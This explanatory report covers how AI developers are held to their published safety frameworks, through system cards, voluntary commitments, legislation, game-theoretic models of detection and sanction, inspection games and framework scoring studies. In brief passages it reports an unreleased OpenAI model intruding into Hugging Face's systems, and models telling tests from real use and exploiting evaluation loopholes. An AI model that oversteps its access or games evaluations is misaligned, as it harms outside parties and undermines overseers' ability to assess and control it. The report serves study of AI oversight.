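# How AI developers are held to their published safety commitments when they release models

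## What developers promise, and what counts as breaking a promise

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer states which dangerous abilities it will test its models for, what safeguards it will put in place if a model has them, and when it will hold a model back. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has its Preparedness Framework, Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has its Responsible Scaling Policy, and about ten other companies have something similar. The developers wrote these policies themselves, and for the first few years following them was voluntary. A developer can follow its policy only as far as it chooses unless someone notices when a release does not match the policy, someone with influence cares, and the developer faces some consequence.

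### One clause, taken apart

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that triggers specified safeguards or a pause once a model reaches it.

For example, a model crosses OpenAI's High threshold in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", including by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of security flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI must then have security controls of a set standard around the model, and safeguards against misuse before it offers the model to anyone outside the company. For large-scale use by its own staff, it must also have safeguards against misalignment,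 meaning the risk that the model itself acts against its developer's intentions. A model crosses the higher Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

At OpenAI, staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, a Safeguards Report describes the planned protections and how well they work, and the group judges whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The group then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to release the model and may accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for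 one-year terms and can decide without the group's participation. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them.

The developer promises that if a model has a given capability, specified protections will be in place. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) treats this if-then form as the core of a good framework, with a commitment to pause if the developer cannot put those protections in place. At OpenAI, people inside the company decide both whether the model has the capability and whether the protections are in place.

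### What the public sees

Outsiders learn how a developer applied its framework mostly from the system card, the report the developer publishes with a model. For major deployments, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each area and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model crosses a High threshold, OpenAI also promises to describe the safeguards. It reserves the right to redact or summarise this information, for instance to protect intellectual property.

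OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) shows the cybersecurity clause in use. The February 2026 launch of this programming model was the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had tested the model on professional-level hacking puzzles; CVE-Bench, in which the model must exploit real flaws in web applications; and Cyber Range, a set of multi-step attacks on a simulated network. It ran 34 of the 40 CVE-Bench tasks because of technical trouble with the rest. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach the preset level on all three tests.

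OpenAI applied the safeguards because it could not rule out the ability, without concluding that the model had it. The company regarded success on all the tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because the simulated networks had no defenders who might interrupt an attack and the puzzles tested isolated skills. The Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership had judged that the model's predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, fell short of High because it lacked the required consistency. On CVE-Bench, the test that OpenAI links to consistency, the two models scored 87% and 90%.

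### Public, limited and internal release

A model release can be public (to any customer), limited (to selected customers) or internal (to the developer's own staff). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar sequence of research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

A developer's obligations depend on the type of release. The Preparedness Framework allows restricting access to trusted users as a safeguard, so a limited release can satisfy a clause that a public release of the same model would breach. Internal release also matters, because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models inside the company grow as the models improve.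 OpenAI was responding partly to an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the intruder was an unreleased OpenAI model. Unlike a public launch, an internal release may leave no trace that outsiders can compare with the developer's policy.

### Where the promises came from

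In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first major set of promises to a government, agreeing to eight voluntary commitments with the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe the commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The companies agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities, using both their own and outside testers; share information about risks; protect their model weights (the files that make up a trained model); reward people who report flaws; help users recognise AI-generated content; report publicly on capabilities and safety; research risks to society; and work on society's greatest challenges.

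The July commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, so a company that trailed its rivals could release a new model that they didn't cover. Under the September text, a new model was instead compared with the company's own most advanced model. Neither the White House nor the companies set up a way to monitor compliance, and Wang and colleagues later had to score the companies on what they had chosen to disclose.

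The companies' own frameworks began to appear the same autumn. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in the AGORA catalogue of AI governance documents, dates Anthropic's first version to 19 September 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December. In May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, companies made further voluntary promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Stelling and colleagues count twelve developers with published frameworks in the period after that summit. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025, and add that most such risk management was still voluntary.

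Legislators then began to build on the documents. Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers that sign the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act must give a framework to the EU's AI Office.

One effect has been to split developers' promises across documents. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under the Californian law and as the public summary of the framework it must have under the European code. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and includes practices that go beyond what the law requires. The two policies set different thresholds for harm. The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands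 of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the newer document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Similarly, version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes only the measures Anthropic considers most central and leaves legal duties that differ from them to separate documents. Anyone who alleges a broken promise therefore has to say which document contained it, because a developer could, in principle, depart from its voluntary policy and still comply with the one it wrote for regulators.

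### Five kinds of inconsistency

An inconsistency is a mismatch between a developer's published commitment and what the developer did. The term covers quite different kinds of mismatch. Suppose an invented developer, Larkfield, is about to release a model called Larkfield-3.

1. A required safeguard is missing. Larkfield's framework demands a misuse filter on any model past the High threshold; Larkfield-3 is past it, and the company switches the filter on three weeks after launch.
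2. A required test or report is missing or late. Larkfield promises a system card on the day of release and publishes it six weeks afterwards.
3. The developer reads an ambiguous clause in its own favour. The framework demands extra safeguards before "large-scale" internal use; Larkfield gives the model to 400 engineers and calls it a pilot.
4. The developer changes the policy shortly before a release. Nine days before launch, Larkfield deletes its requirement for outside testing.
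5. A public statement about practice is untrue. Larkfield announces that outside experts tested the final model, when they had tested only an earlier version.

These five cases call for different evidence. Anyone can check the dates to establish that a system card is late, but showing that a filter was off requires access to the product or to someone who worked on it. Everyone may know about the 400 engineers and still disagree about what "large-scale" means. Deleting the testing requirement leaves no mismatch between the policy in force and the release, so a critic has to compare versions and dates and then argue that the timing matters. The false announcement can be the most serious of the five even if the testing met every requirement, because customers and officials may have relied on what was announced.

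A developer's framework can allow departures that look like breaches. OpenAI, for example, reserves the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. A developer that met the conditions of such a clause would not be breaking its promise.

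### Detection, attention, sanction

A developer faces consequences for an inconsistency only if three things happen in order. The first is detection, when someone outside the release decision finds the mismatch and can document it. That person may be a journalist, an employee or a member of a watchdog group, an organisation that checks developers against their commitments. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, any employee can report a suspected violation and ask for a summary of the test results. The second is attention, when people who can penalise the developer, such as customers, staff, investors, lawmakers or regulators, learn of the finding and take it up. The third is sanction, which can range from lost reputation or departing staff to a forced correction, a fine or a court order.

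Larkfield's missing filter could go uncorrected for three reasons. People outside the launch team might never learn that the filter was off. An engineer might find out but report it on a blog that few people read. Or newspapers might cover the story, but customers might only complain and then renew their contracts, while regulators might lack the power to act. If each of the three steps (detection, publicity and enforcement) succeeded half the time, one inconsistency in eight would end in a sanction. Better detection would achieve little if hardly anyone read the findings.

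This also makes a lack of consequences hard to interpret. A developer that has never faced any for breaking its policy may have followed the policy, broken it without anyone noticing, or broken it in front of people who did not mind.

### Why a mismatch is hard to establish

Many clauses are too vague to establish clearly when a developer has broken them. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the High threshold in cybersecurity depends on what counts as a "reasonably hardened" target, and the safeguards depend on what "sufficiently" minimises a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, raises both problems and adds that a model might give human hackers an enormous boost and still fall below the threshold, because the threshold refers to automating attacks. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve frameworks use phrases such as "may consider"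 or "as appropriate" about steps as serious as pausing development, which makes it hard to determine whether a developer has kept its commitments. They allow that some of this discretion may be pragmatic. Developers are writing rules for abilities that no model yet has, and a precise rule can also cause problems if it is wrong.

The verbs in a commitment can be as ambiguous as its thresholds. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached a Critical level. On 18 August 2026, according to Axios, it was still rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Unless OpenAI finished the revision in between, a model reached Critical before the expected update. Whether that broke a promise depends on whether "we expect" was a promise,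 and it reads more like a forecast.

Developers sometimes clarify their wording when outsiders point out that it is unclear. After readers questioned the wording of version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) issued version 3.1 in April, which defined the threshold for AI research and development more clearly. Anthropic said the substance had not significantly changed.

Developers don't publish much of the relevant evidence. OpenAI's Capabilities and Safeguards Reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, and the public sees only what the company includes in the system card. Wang and colleagues point out that, of the White House commitments, only the one on public reporting committed companies to publishing proof, so a company may have kept the others without publishing any evidence. The lack of a published document is therefore weak evidence that a company lacks a safeguard.

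Outside assessors could narrow this gap, but their access has so far been limited. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November the company announced a programme with staff from four organisations, but several researchers thought it fell well short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not approved in advance.

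The developer also judges for itself whether its model has crossed a threshold. Both of OpenAI's policies call for a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence, with test scores as one input. With GPT-5.3-Codex, the company used that discretion to err on the side of caution. The same discretion would let a less careful developer dismiss high scores by citing the limits of its tests, then say its model hadn't crossed the threshold. An outsider with only the system card would struggle to prove it wrong.

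A developer can judge its model honestly and still miss a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. The Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for systems that "reach" High capability, whether or not anyone has noticed. A developer whose tests missed such an ability could therefore breach that clause in good faith, and neither it nor its critics would know until the ability appeared in use.

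## Formal models: when a promise is worth keeping

Game theorists have mostly studied developers that know what they promised and keep the promise only if they benefit from doing so. Some breaches of safety frameworks aren't deliberate, though, and few real companies are so single-minded. Staff who believe in a policy may follow it even when that hurts the company. The assumption is still useful for working out how strong outside pressure would have to be if nothing else made a developer keep its promises.

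### The deterrence condition

A self-interested developer weighs what it would gain by breaking a promise against what it expects to lose, which depends on detection, attention and sanction. It keeps a costly promise only if:

chance of detection × chance of attention × sanction > gain from breaking the promise

The chance of attention here means the chance that people take up a breach once someone has found it. Suppose outsiders detect half of all breaches, people with influence take up one in five of those, and the sanction costs the developer $1 million. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × $1 million, or $100,000. The developer will keep a promise only if doing so costs less than $100,000. For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, launching a week early could easily be worth more than that.

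In this example, perfect detection would only double the expected loss, to $200,000, while perfect attention would raise it to $500,000. The two probabilities can't go above one, but the sanction has no upper limit, so a large enough sanction can make up for poor detection. At the same odds, a sanction of $100 million would be needed to deter a gain of $10 million.

*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) applies this reasoning to a narrower duty, the removal of particular data from a trained model. The operator's payoff is the value of its model minus the expected loss from non-compliance. That loss includes a fine and the drop in the model's performance when the operator is forced to remove the data properly. A forced correction can therefore deter even without a fine, because it takes back some, though not all, of what the developer gained. If Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier, switches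 on its missing filter after three weeks, it has still had three weeks of sales.

### Lost customers as the only penalty

In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) asked whether press coverage could keep developers acting safely without a regulator. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing better, so successful strategies spread.

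The model has two populations, creators and users. A creator makes either a safe product or an unsafe one, and the safe one costs c_c more. The creator earns b_c each time a user adopts its product. The user gains b_u from a safe product and loses c_u, which is larger than b_u, from an unsafe one.

Some users always adopt and some never do. Others follow the media. Reliable outlets investigate creators and identify them correctly with probability q, and their followers pay c_i for the information. Unreliable outlets cost nothing and are right half the time, which makes their advice a coin toss. The payoffs are:

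| User's strategy | User's payoff, safe product | User's payoff, unsafe product | Safe creator's payoff | Unsafe creator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −c_c | 0 |
| Always adopt | b_u | −c_u | b_c − c_c | b_c |
| Follow unreliable media | 0.5b_u | −0.5c_u | 0.5b_c − c_c | 0.5b_c |
| Follow reliable media | qb_u − c_i | −(1 − q)c_u − c_i | qb_c − c_c | (1 − q)b_c |

If users always adopt a creator's product, the creator saves the cost of safety, c_c, by being unsafe and loses no sales. The same is true if its users follow unreliable media, whose verdicts are random and so favour neither safe nor unsafe creators. Only users who follow reliable media buy more often from safe creators.

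The paper doesn't state how reliable the media must be, but the answer follows from its table. If all users follow reliable media, a safe creator earns qb_c − c_c and an unsafe one earns (1 − q)b_c, so the safe creator earns more only if (2q − 1)b_c > c_c. If a sale is worth 4 (b_c) and safety costs 1 (c_c), the media must be right more than 62.5% of the time. At 60%, the unsafe creator earns 1.6 and the safe one 1.4. The paper's main runs use values of 0.4 and 0.1, which give the same threshold because their ratio is the same.

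If only a share m of users follow reliable media, the table gives m(2q − 1)b_c > c_c, which is the deterrence condition again. The accuracy of the media determines detection, the share of users who follow them is attention, the lost sale is the sanction, and the money saved on safety is the gain. If the media are right 80% of the time, and the values are still 4 and 1, at least about 42% of all users must follow them.

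Correia da Fonseca and colleagues used replicator equations to model how behaviour changes over time. In these equations, a strategy's share of its population grows when it earns more than the average and shrinks when it earns less. Starting from equal shares of every strategy, they varied the accuracy of the media, the price of reports and the cost of safety. Cooperation, meaning safe products that users adopt, survived over a wide range of values but broke down when safety cost more than about 0.25, with a sale worth 0.4. Under the payoffs in the table, safety could cost up to 0.32 if every user followed media that were right 90% of the time, so the lower limit probably reflects the users who don't.

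The outcome also depended on the starting point. In one pair of runs with identical costs, a population that began with 50% safe creators kept cycling between more and less safety, while one that began with 45% collapsed until every creator was unsafe and no user adopted anything. Of nearly 1.2 million starting points, 38.6% led to that collapse.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also simulated 100 users and 50 creators as individuals who occasionally try a strategy at random. The results were similar, except that these populations could recover from a collapse. For an industry to do the same, some developer would have to pay for safety while customers distrusted all developers, and some customers would have to notice.

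### Why attention decays

The cycles arise because safe products make reports about safety less useful. The table shows when this happens. Let y be the share of creators who are safe, and compare a user who follows reliable media with one who trusts everyone. The reader gains when a report exposes an unsafe product, loses when a report wrongly warns against a safe one, and pays for the reports either way. Paying for reports beats trusting everyone only if:

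q × c_u × (1 − y) − (1 − q) × b_u × y > c_i

Suppose a safe product is worth 1 to the user and an unsafe one is worth −2, the media are right 80% of the time, and reports cost 0.1. Paying for reports stops being worthwhile once more than 83% of creators are safe. At 90%, relying on even free reports would leave the user slightly worse off, because the user would lose more by rejecting safe products after false alarms than they would gain by avoiding the few unsafe ones.

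The same table shows that if fewer than about 42% of creators are safe, the user does better by adopting nothing than by paying for reports. Users in this example therefore have a reason to follow the media only when between 42% and 83% of creators are safe.

Once users stop reading reports, a creator can cut its spending on safety and lose few sales. Unsafe products then spread, which makes reports valuable again, and users go back to reading them. More accurate and cheaper reports delay the decline in readership. With media that are right 95% of the time and cost 0.02, reading is worthwhile until about 96% of creators are safe. It is never worthwhile when all creators are safe, because the reports can then only be redundant or wrong. Readership declines in the model even without boredom or a crowded news cycle, though real audiences may also lose interest for those reasons.

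In this model, a user deals with a developer only once. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models repeated interactions and defines trust as checking less often. One kind of user checks every time until the developer has been safe three times in a row, then checks only a quarter of the time. Each check lowers the user's payoff, and a developer that releases an unsafe product incurs a penalty.

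When checks cost little, all developers soon became safe, even though the penalty was 0.1 and safety cost 0.5. Over ten rounds, a safe developer earns an average of 3.5 per round. An unsafe one earns 3.9 from users who never check but only 0.39 from users who check, because they leave after the first round. So safety earns more as long as at least about 11% of users check and the rest adopt blindly. A small group of careful users can therefore protect everyone else, provided that they leave at the first breach and don't come back while the developer is unsafe.

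When a check cost 0.5, an eighth of what a safe product was worth to the user, attention and safety rose and fell in cycles. When it cost 1, users stopped checking, developers took advantage of them, and users eventually abandoned the technology. Bashir and colleagues conclude that safe, widely used AI needs a penalty larger than the cost of safety, and checks that cost little enough for users to make them at least occasionally.

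### When good reporting weakens the regulator

*Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models the commentators who produce the reports, such as journalists and other opinion leaders, as self-interested too. A commentator can spend resources to investigate or can guess. It gains reputation if it is right and loses it if it is wrong.

In this model, commentators gain from investigating only if the cost is less than the product of three quantities: the share of users who follow them, the chance that a guess would be wrong, and the reputation at stake. If an investigation costs 5 and guesses are wrong half the time, the reputation at stake must be worth more than 10 when every user follows the commentators, and more than 20 when half of them do. Commentators therefore have less reason to investigate when fewer users follow them.

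Balabanova and colleagues also add a regulator, which can pay for effective oversight or do nothing. The regulator benefits when people adopt AI, for example through taxes on sales. They compare two versions of the model.

In the first version, commentators investigate developers. When the reports are accurate, users avoid unsafe products, so developers make safe ones. The regulator then has no violations to catch. In an example where adoption is worth 4 to the regulator and oversight reduces its payoff by 0.5, its payoff is 3.5 with oversight and 4 without, so regulators in the model stop investing in oversight.

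In the second version, commentators investigate the regulator, and users adopt AI only if they learn that oversight is effective. The regulator now earns 3.5 if it oversees developers effectively and nothing if it doesn't. An unsafe product would save developers 0.5 but bring a penalty of 1.5, so they choose safety. This arrangement can be stable, whereas full cooperation was never stable in the model without a regulator. Stability requires that adoption be worth more to the regulator than oversight costs, that the penalty exceed the cost of safety, and that commentators have enough reputation at stake.

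The two papers together suggest a danger that neither models. Good reporting could lead a regulator to cut back, and the resulting safety could make users lose interest in the reports. Developers might then face pressure from neither. How likely this is depends on what motivates the regulator. An agency with a legal duty to inspect and a fixed budget has less reason to cut back than the one in the model, which benefits from the growth of the industry it oversees.

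### Promises with weak and strong punishment

In all these models, developers act safely or unsafely without having promised anything. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds the promise to the game. Two developers race for a large prize. A developer that takes safety precautions pays a cost and moves at speed 1. Skipping them avoids the cost and raises its speed to 1.5, but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

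At these speeds, both developers do better by skipping precautions if the risk of disaster is below about 33%, and safety prevails if the risk is above about 78%. Between those levels, both do better if both take precautions than if neither does, but each is tempted to skip them. With a 60% risk, the paper's formulas give each developer an average payoff per round of 51 if both take precautions and about 31 if neither does. If only one does, it gets less than 1 and the other gets 61.

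Before the race, the developers can commit to safety, and the commitment takes effect only if both agree. If a developer commits and then skips precautions, its rival in one version of the model, or an outside institution in another, can punish it by slowing it down. A developer that openly refuses to commit can take risks without punishment.

When developers could punish a rival effectively while slowing themselves only a little, those that kept their commitments and punished cheats became dominant in the lower part of the range of risk where cheating was tempting. At higher risks, most developers were safe without any commitment. When punishing slowed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers that signed and then cheated survived. This may be because effective punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, which leaves the punisher faster. When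 punishment slows both equally, the punisher's speed drops to zero.

Han and colleagues compared punishment with and without the option to commit, but they didn't test commitments without punishment. Their payoffs imply that an unpunished promise would do nothing to reduce the temptation to cheat. A developer that signs and cheats, facing one that signs and complies, gets the same payoff as it would in a race without promises, minus any cost of signing, which both incur. The promise may even help the cheat by persuading a rival to slow down.

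The punishment in this model fits the offense unusually well because it takes away the speed that a developer gained by cheating. A fine offsets that advantage only if it is large compared with the prize. Under SB 53, large AI developers also have less freedom to refuse to make commitments, though they can still write a weak framework. A developer that promises little keeps much of the freedom of one that never signed, and gives up less if it has to comply.

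### How to check a few developers out of many

A watchdog group or regulator with a small staff can't check every promise at every release. Inspection games model this problem, with an inspector who has limited resources trying to catch someone who has a reason to break the rules. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) explains why both sides need to be unpredictable. The inspector would rather save its effort if the other side is obeying the rules, and the other side would rather obey only when the inspector is coming.

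Suppose an inspector can check only one of Larkfield's next two releases. Larkfield gains 1 from a breach that goes unnoticed and loses 1 if the inspector catches it. If Larkfield knows that the inspector always checks the second release, it cheats on the first and gains 1. Under von Stengel's formula, the inspector checks the first release with probability one third and otherwise saves the check for the second. If Larkfield cheats on the first release, it has a two-thirds chance of gaining 1 and a one-third chance of losing 1, for an expected gain of one third. If it waits and cheats on the second release only when the check has already been used, its expected gain is also one third. Random timing therefore cuts Larkfield's expected gain from 1 to one third. Deciding by a fair coin toss would work less well, because Larkfield could wait and expect to gain one half.

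An inspector can do better still by committing publicly to the odds of an inspection while keeping the dates secret. Von Stengel shows that the other side then obeys the rules until the inspections run out, after which it can cheat freely. An inspector should therefore avoid using all its inspections early in the year, or at least keep developers from learning that it has.

The same logic applies to choosing among several developers. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014) models an auditor who commits to a random inspection policy and can inspect only k of a larger number of targets, so the probabilities of inspection across all targets add up to at most k. The paper considers an organisation trying to stop insiders from misusing personal records, but the limit on inspections works the same way for N developers.

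Suppose an inspector can check two of ten developers, a check always uncovers any breach, and each breach found costs the developer $1 million. If the inspector always checks the same two, the other eight can break their commitments without penalty. An announced rotation has a similar flaw, because each developer knows when it will be checked. If the inspector picks two at random, every developer has a 20% chance of being checked, so a breach carries an expected loss of $200,000.

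Equal odds are a poor choice if some developers have more to gain. Suppose two of the ten would gain $500,000 from a breach and the other eight $100,000. A 20% chance of inspection deters the eight but not the two. The inspector could instead give each of the two a 55% chance of inspection and each of the eight an 11.25% chance. These chances still add up to two checks, and every developer now expects to lose more from a breach than it would gain. In general, each developer's chance of inspection must exceed its gain divided by the sanction. If the chances needed add up to more than k, the inspector can't deter everyone. It must find more staff, secure a larger sanction or leave undeterred the breaches that would do the least harm.

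Unlike watchdog groups, auditors in Blocki and colleagues' model can choose how harshly to punish, though harsher punishment also leaves them worse off. The model also allows for auditors who lack the expertise or authority to inspect certain targets, which is a common problem in auditing AI developers. If no inspector can check a promise, such as one about filters during internal use, the chance of inspection is zero however large the budget.

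A developer that knows this can put its effort into the promises that outsiders can check and neglect the rest. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) studies a related problem, in which an auditor publishes statistics on a system's failures with random noise added to protect privacy. The developer responds to how the auditor divides its effort among the statistics, and the paper derives what it calls a strategic blind spot. Choosing developers at random would not prevent this neglect if the inspector always looked at the same published documents. The inspector must also vary what it checks unpredictably, which requires access to internal records.

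### How well the models fit AI developers

The replicator equations describe very large populations, and even the simulations by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues had 50 creators. Stelling and colleagues counted only twelve developers, so the 83% threshold from the earlier example is ten safe developers. Users gain from reading reports if nine are safe but not if eleven are, so one company's decision could help to end public scrutiny of all twelve. A large company could also foresee this, whereas the creators in the model only copy whoever is earning more.

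Having few companies can also make monitoring easier. Journalists can follow a dozen companies individually, and a user can ask about one company's record without estimating how safe the industry is on average. Inspection theory doesn't settle which effect is stronger. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) models one inspector facing a large number of inspectees, and *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) leaves finite numbers of agents, imperfect verification and more varied penalties to future work.

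The formal models also assume that users can leave easily, but a company that has built its software around one developer's AI may stay even after reading a damning report. If only a share w of the users who read a warning can act on it, and everyone follows reliable media, the creator's condition becomes w(2q − 1)b_c > c_c. With a sale worth 4 and safety costing 1, the media must be right more than 75% of the time if half the users can leave. If only a quarter can, even perfect reporting doesn't make safety worthwhile for the creator. Lost customers may not be the main pressure, though. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues mention that Apple apologised and changed its practice after *The Guardian* reported that contractors were listening to Siri recordings. They attribute this to a public backlash, which can hurt a company even if few customers switch.

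Treating safety as a yes-or-no matter also ignores that a developer can choose how large a breach to commit, and that people are less likely to pursue a small one. For example, leaving out a safeguard altogether might gain a developer $400,000 and carry a 50% chance of a $1 million sanction, while adding it a week late might gain $50,000 and carry a 2% chance of the same sanction. The developer would avoid the first breach, which has an expected loss of $500,000, but commit the second, which has an expected loss of $20,000. It could do so again at the next release. Vague promises make things worse, because two careful reporters may disagree about whether a breach occurred, and readers then learn very little from their reports.

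The models fit worst when harm falls on people who aren't customers. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues consider only harm to the user, and acknowledge that including wider harm to society would require a substantially different model. If an unsafe product doesn't harm its user, c_u is zero, and paying for reports never beats trusting everyone. Similarly, Balabanova and colleagues found that when even unsafe AI was slightly useful to users, they always followed the commentators' advice, whether or not anyone had investigated. In Han and colleagues' race, a disaster destroys only the winnings of the developers that took the risk. Their finding that skipping precautions can be best for everyone when the risk is low therefore doesn't count harm to anyone else. Yet safety frameworks exist largely to prevent such harm, including biological attacks and cyberattacks whose victims may never have used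 the model.

Bashir and colleagues model users who benefit even from unsafe products and so have no selfish reason to care about safety. In that case, an industry in which everyone uses unsafe AI is stable if the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety, and one in which everyone uses safe AI is stable only if the penalty is larger than that cost. The model penalizes every unsafe developer that has a customer, but a real developer pays only if someone detects the breach and someone else acts on it. If the chances of those two steps are one half and one fifth, as in the first example, the sanction would have to be more than ten times what the developer saved.

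## Scoring developers from their public documents

The easiest way to inspect a developer is to read what it has published, and several research groups do this systematically. They split a commitment into small questions they can answer from documents, gather each company's documents, score the answers and publish the evidence so that others can check it. A small team can cover every large developer this way, but it sees only what each company chose to publish.

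### The White House commitments

Wang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and gave every company a one or a zero on each, for 480 scores in all. They searched for evidence by hand and then with Perplexity, an AI search service. They counted only material that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or news reports, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

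One indicator concerns access to model weights, which the companies promised to limit to staff "whose job function requires it". OpenAI and Microsoft scored one because both describe a secure research environment with access controls. Anthropic scored zero because its Responsible Scaling Policy discusses tools for managing access but does not specifically say that Anthropic restricts access to the weights. Amazon also scored zero because the scorers found no relevant evidence. These scores reflect what the companies have published, and a zero does not show that any employee could copy the weights.

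Two of the researchers scored every pair separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or about 76%. The whole team discussed the rest. Because roughly half the final scores are ones, two people guessing at random would have agreed about half the time. The 117 disagreements come to about seven per company, and each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small gaps between companies, such as OpenAI's one-indicator lead over Anthropic, mean little.

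The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. The other ten companies averaged 41%. Apple came last with 13%, or four indicators out of 30, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while the others had signed at least 15 months before.

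Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% in their summary, with 11 companies at zero, but their detailed table shows an average of 23%, with ten at zero. The figures differ because Palantir gets no points in the summary and full marks in the table. Companies did best on marking AI-generated content, with an average of 92%, partly because the scorers gave full marks to companies that make no audio or images. Anthropic received four of its 24 points that way.

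All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The scorers credited companies for helpful steps even when their other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

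The scores describe the companies at the end of 2024, before many of them published or rewrote their safety frameworks. Later scorings used different questions, so they can't show whether a company has since improved on these commitments.

### Grading the text of a framework

SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, scores how much AI developers promise in their safety frameworks. In its evaluation, first published in December 2025 and since revised, Stelling and colleagues applied 65 weighted criteria to twelve frameworks. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. A framework scores 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% on one where it meets the highest standard. Firm commitments score higher than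 discretionary ones.

One criterion is whether the framework states the most risk the company will accept, for instance as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance.

In the revised version, Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and the Emirati company G42 with 24%. Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework. Anthropic's score is for the May 2025 version of its policy, not version 3, which it issued in February 2026. A framework combining the best-scoring provision on every criterion would reach 54%, so most companies could improve a great deal by adopting one another's provisions.

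These scores don't measure whether developers follow their own policies, because Stelling and colleagues read only the frameworks. They mention that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share its evaluation results, but under their method that omission could not lower xAI's score of 16%. The criteria closest to measuring adherence reward a company for promising to let someone check it. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on one of these, internal audit.

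SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also used system cards and research papers. The researchers later dropped these sources because large companies publish more of them, and because a paper may describe an experiment that the company has since abandoned. This change makes the scores a fairer comparison of policies but less informative about companies' conduct.

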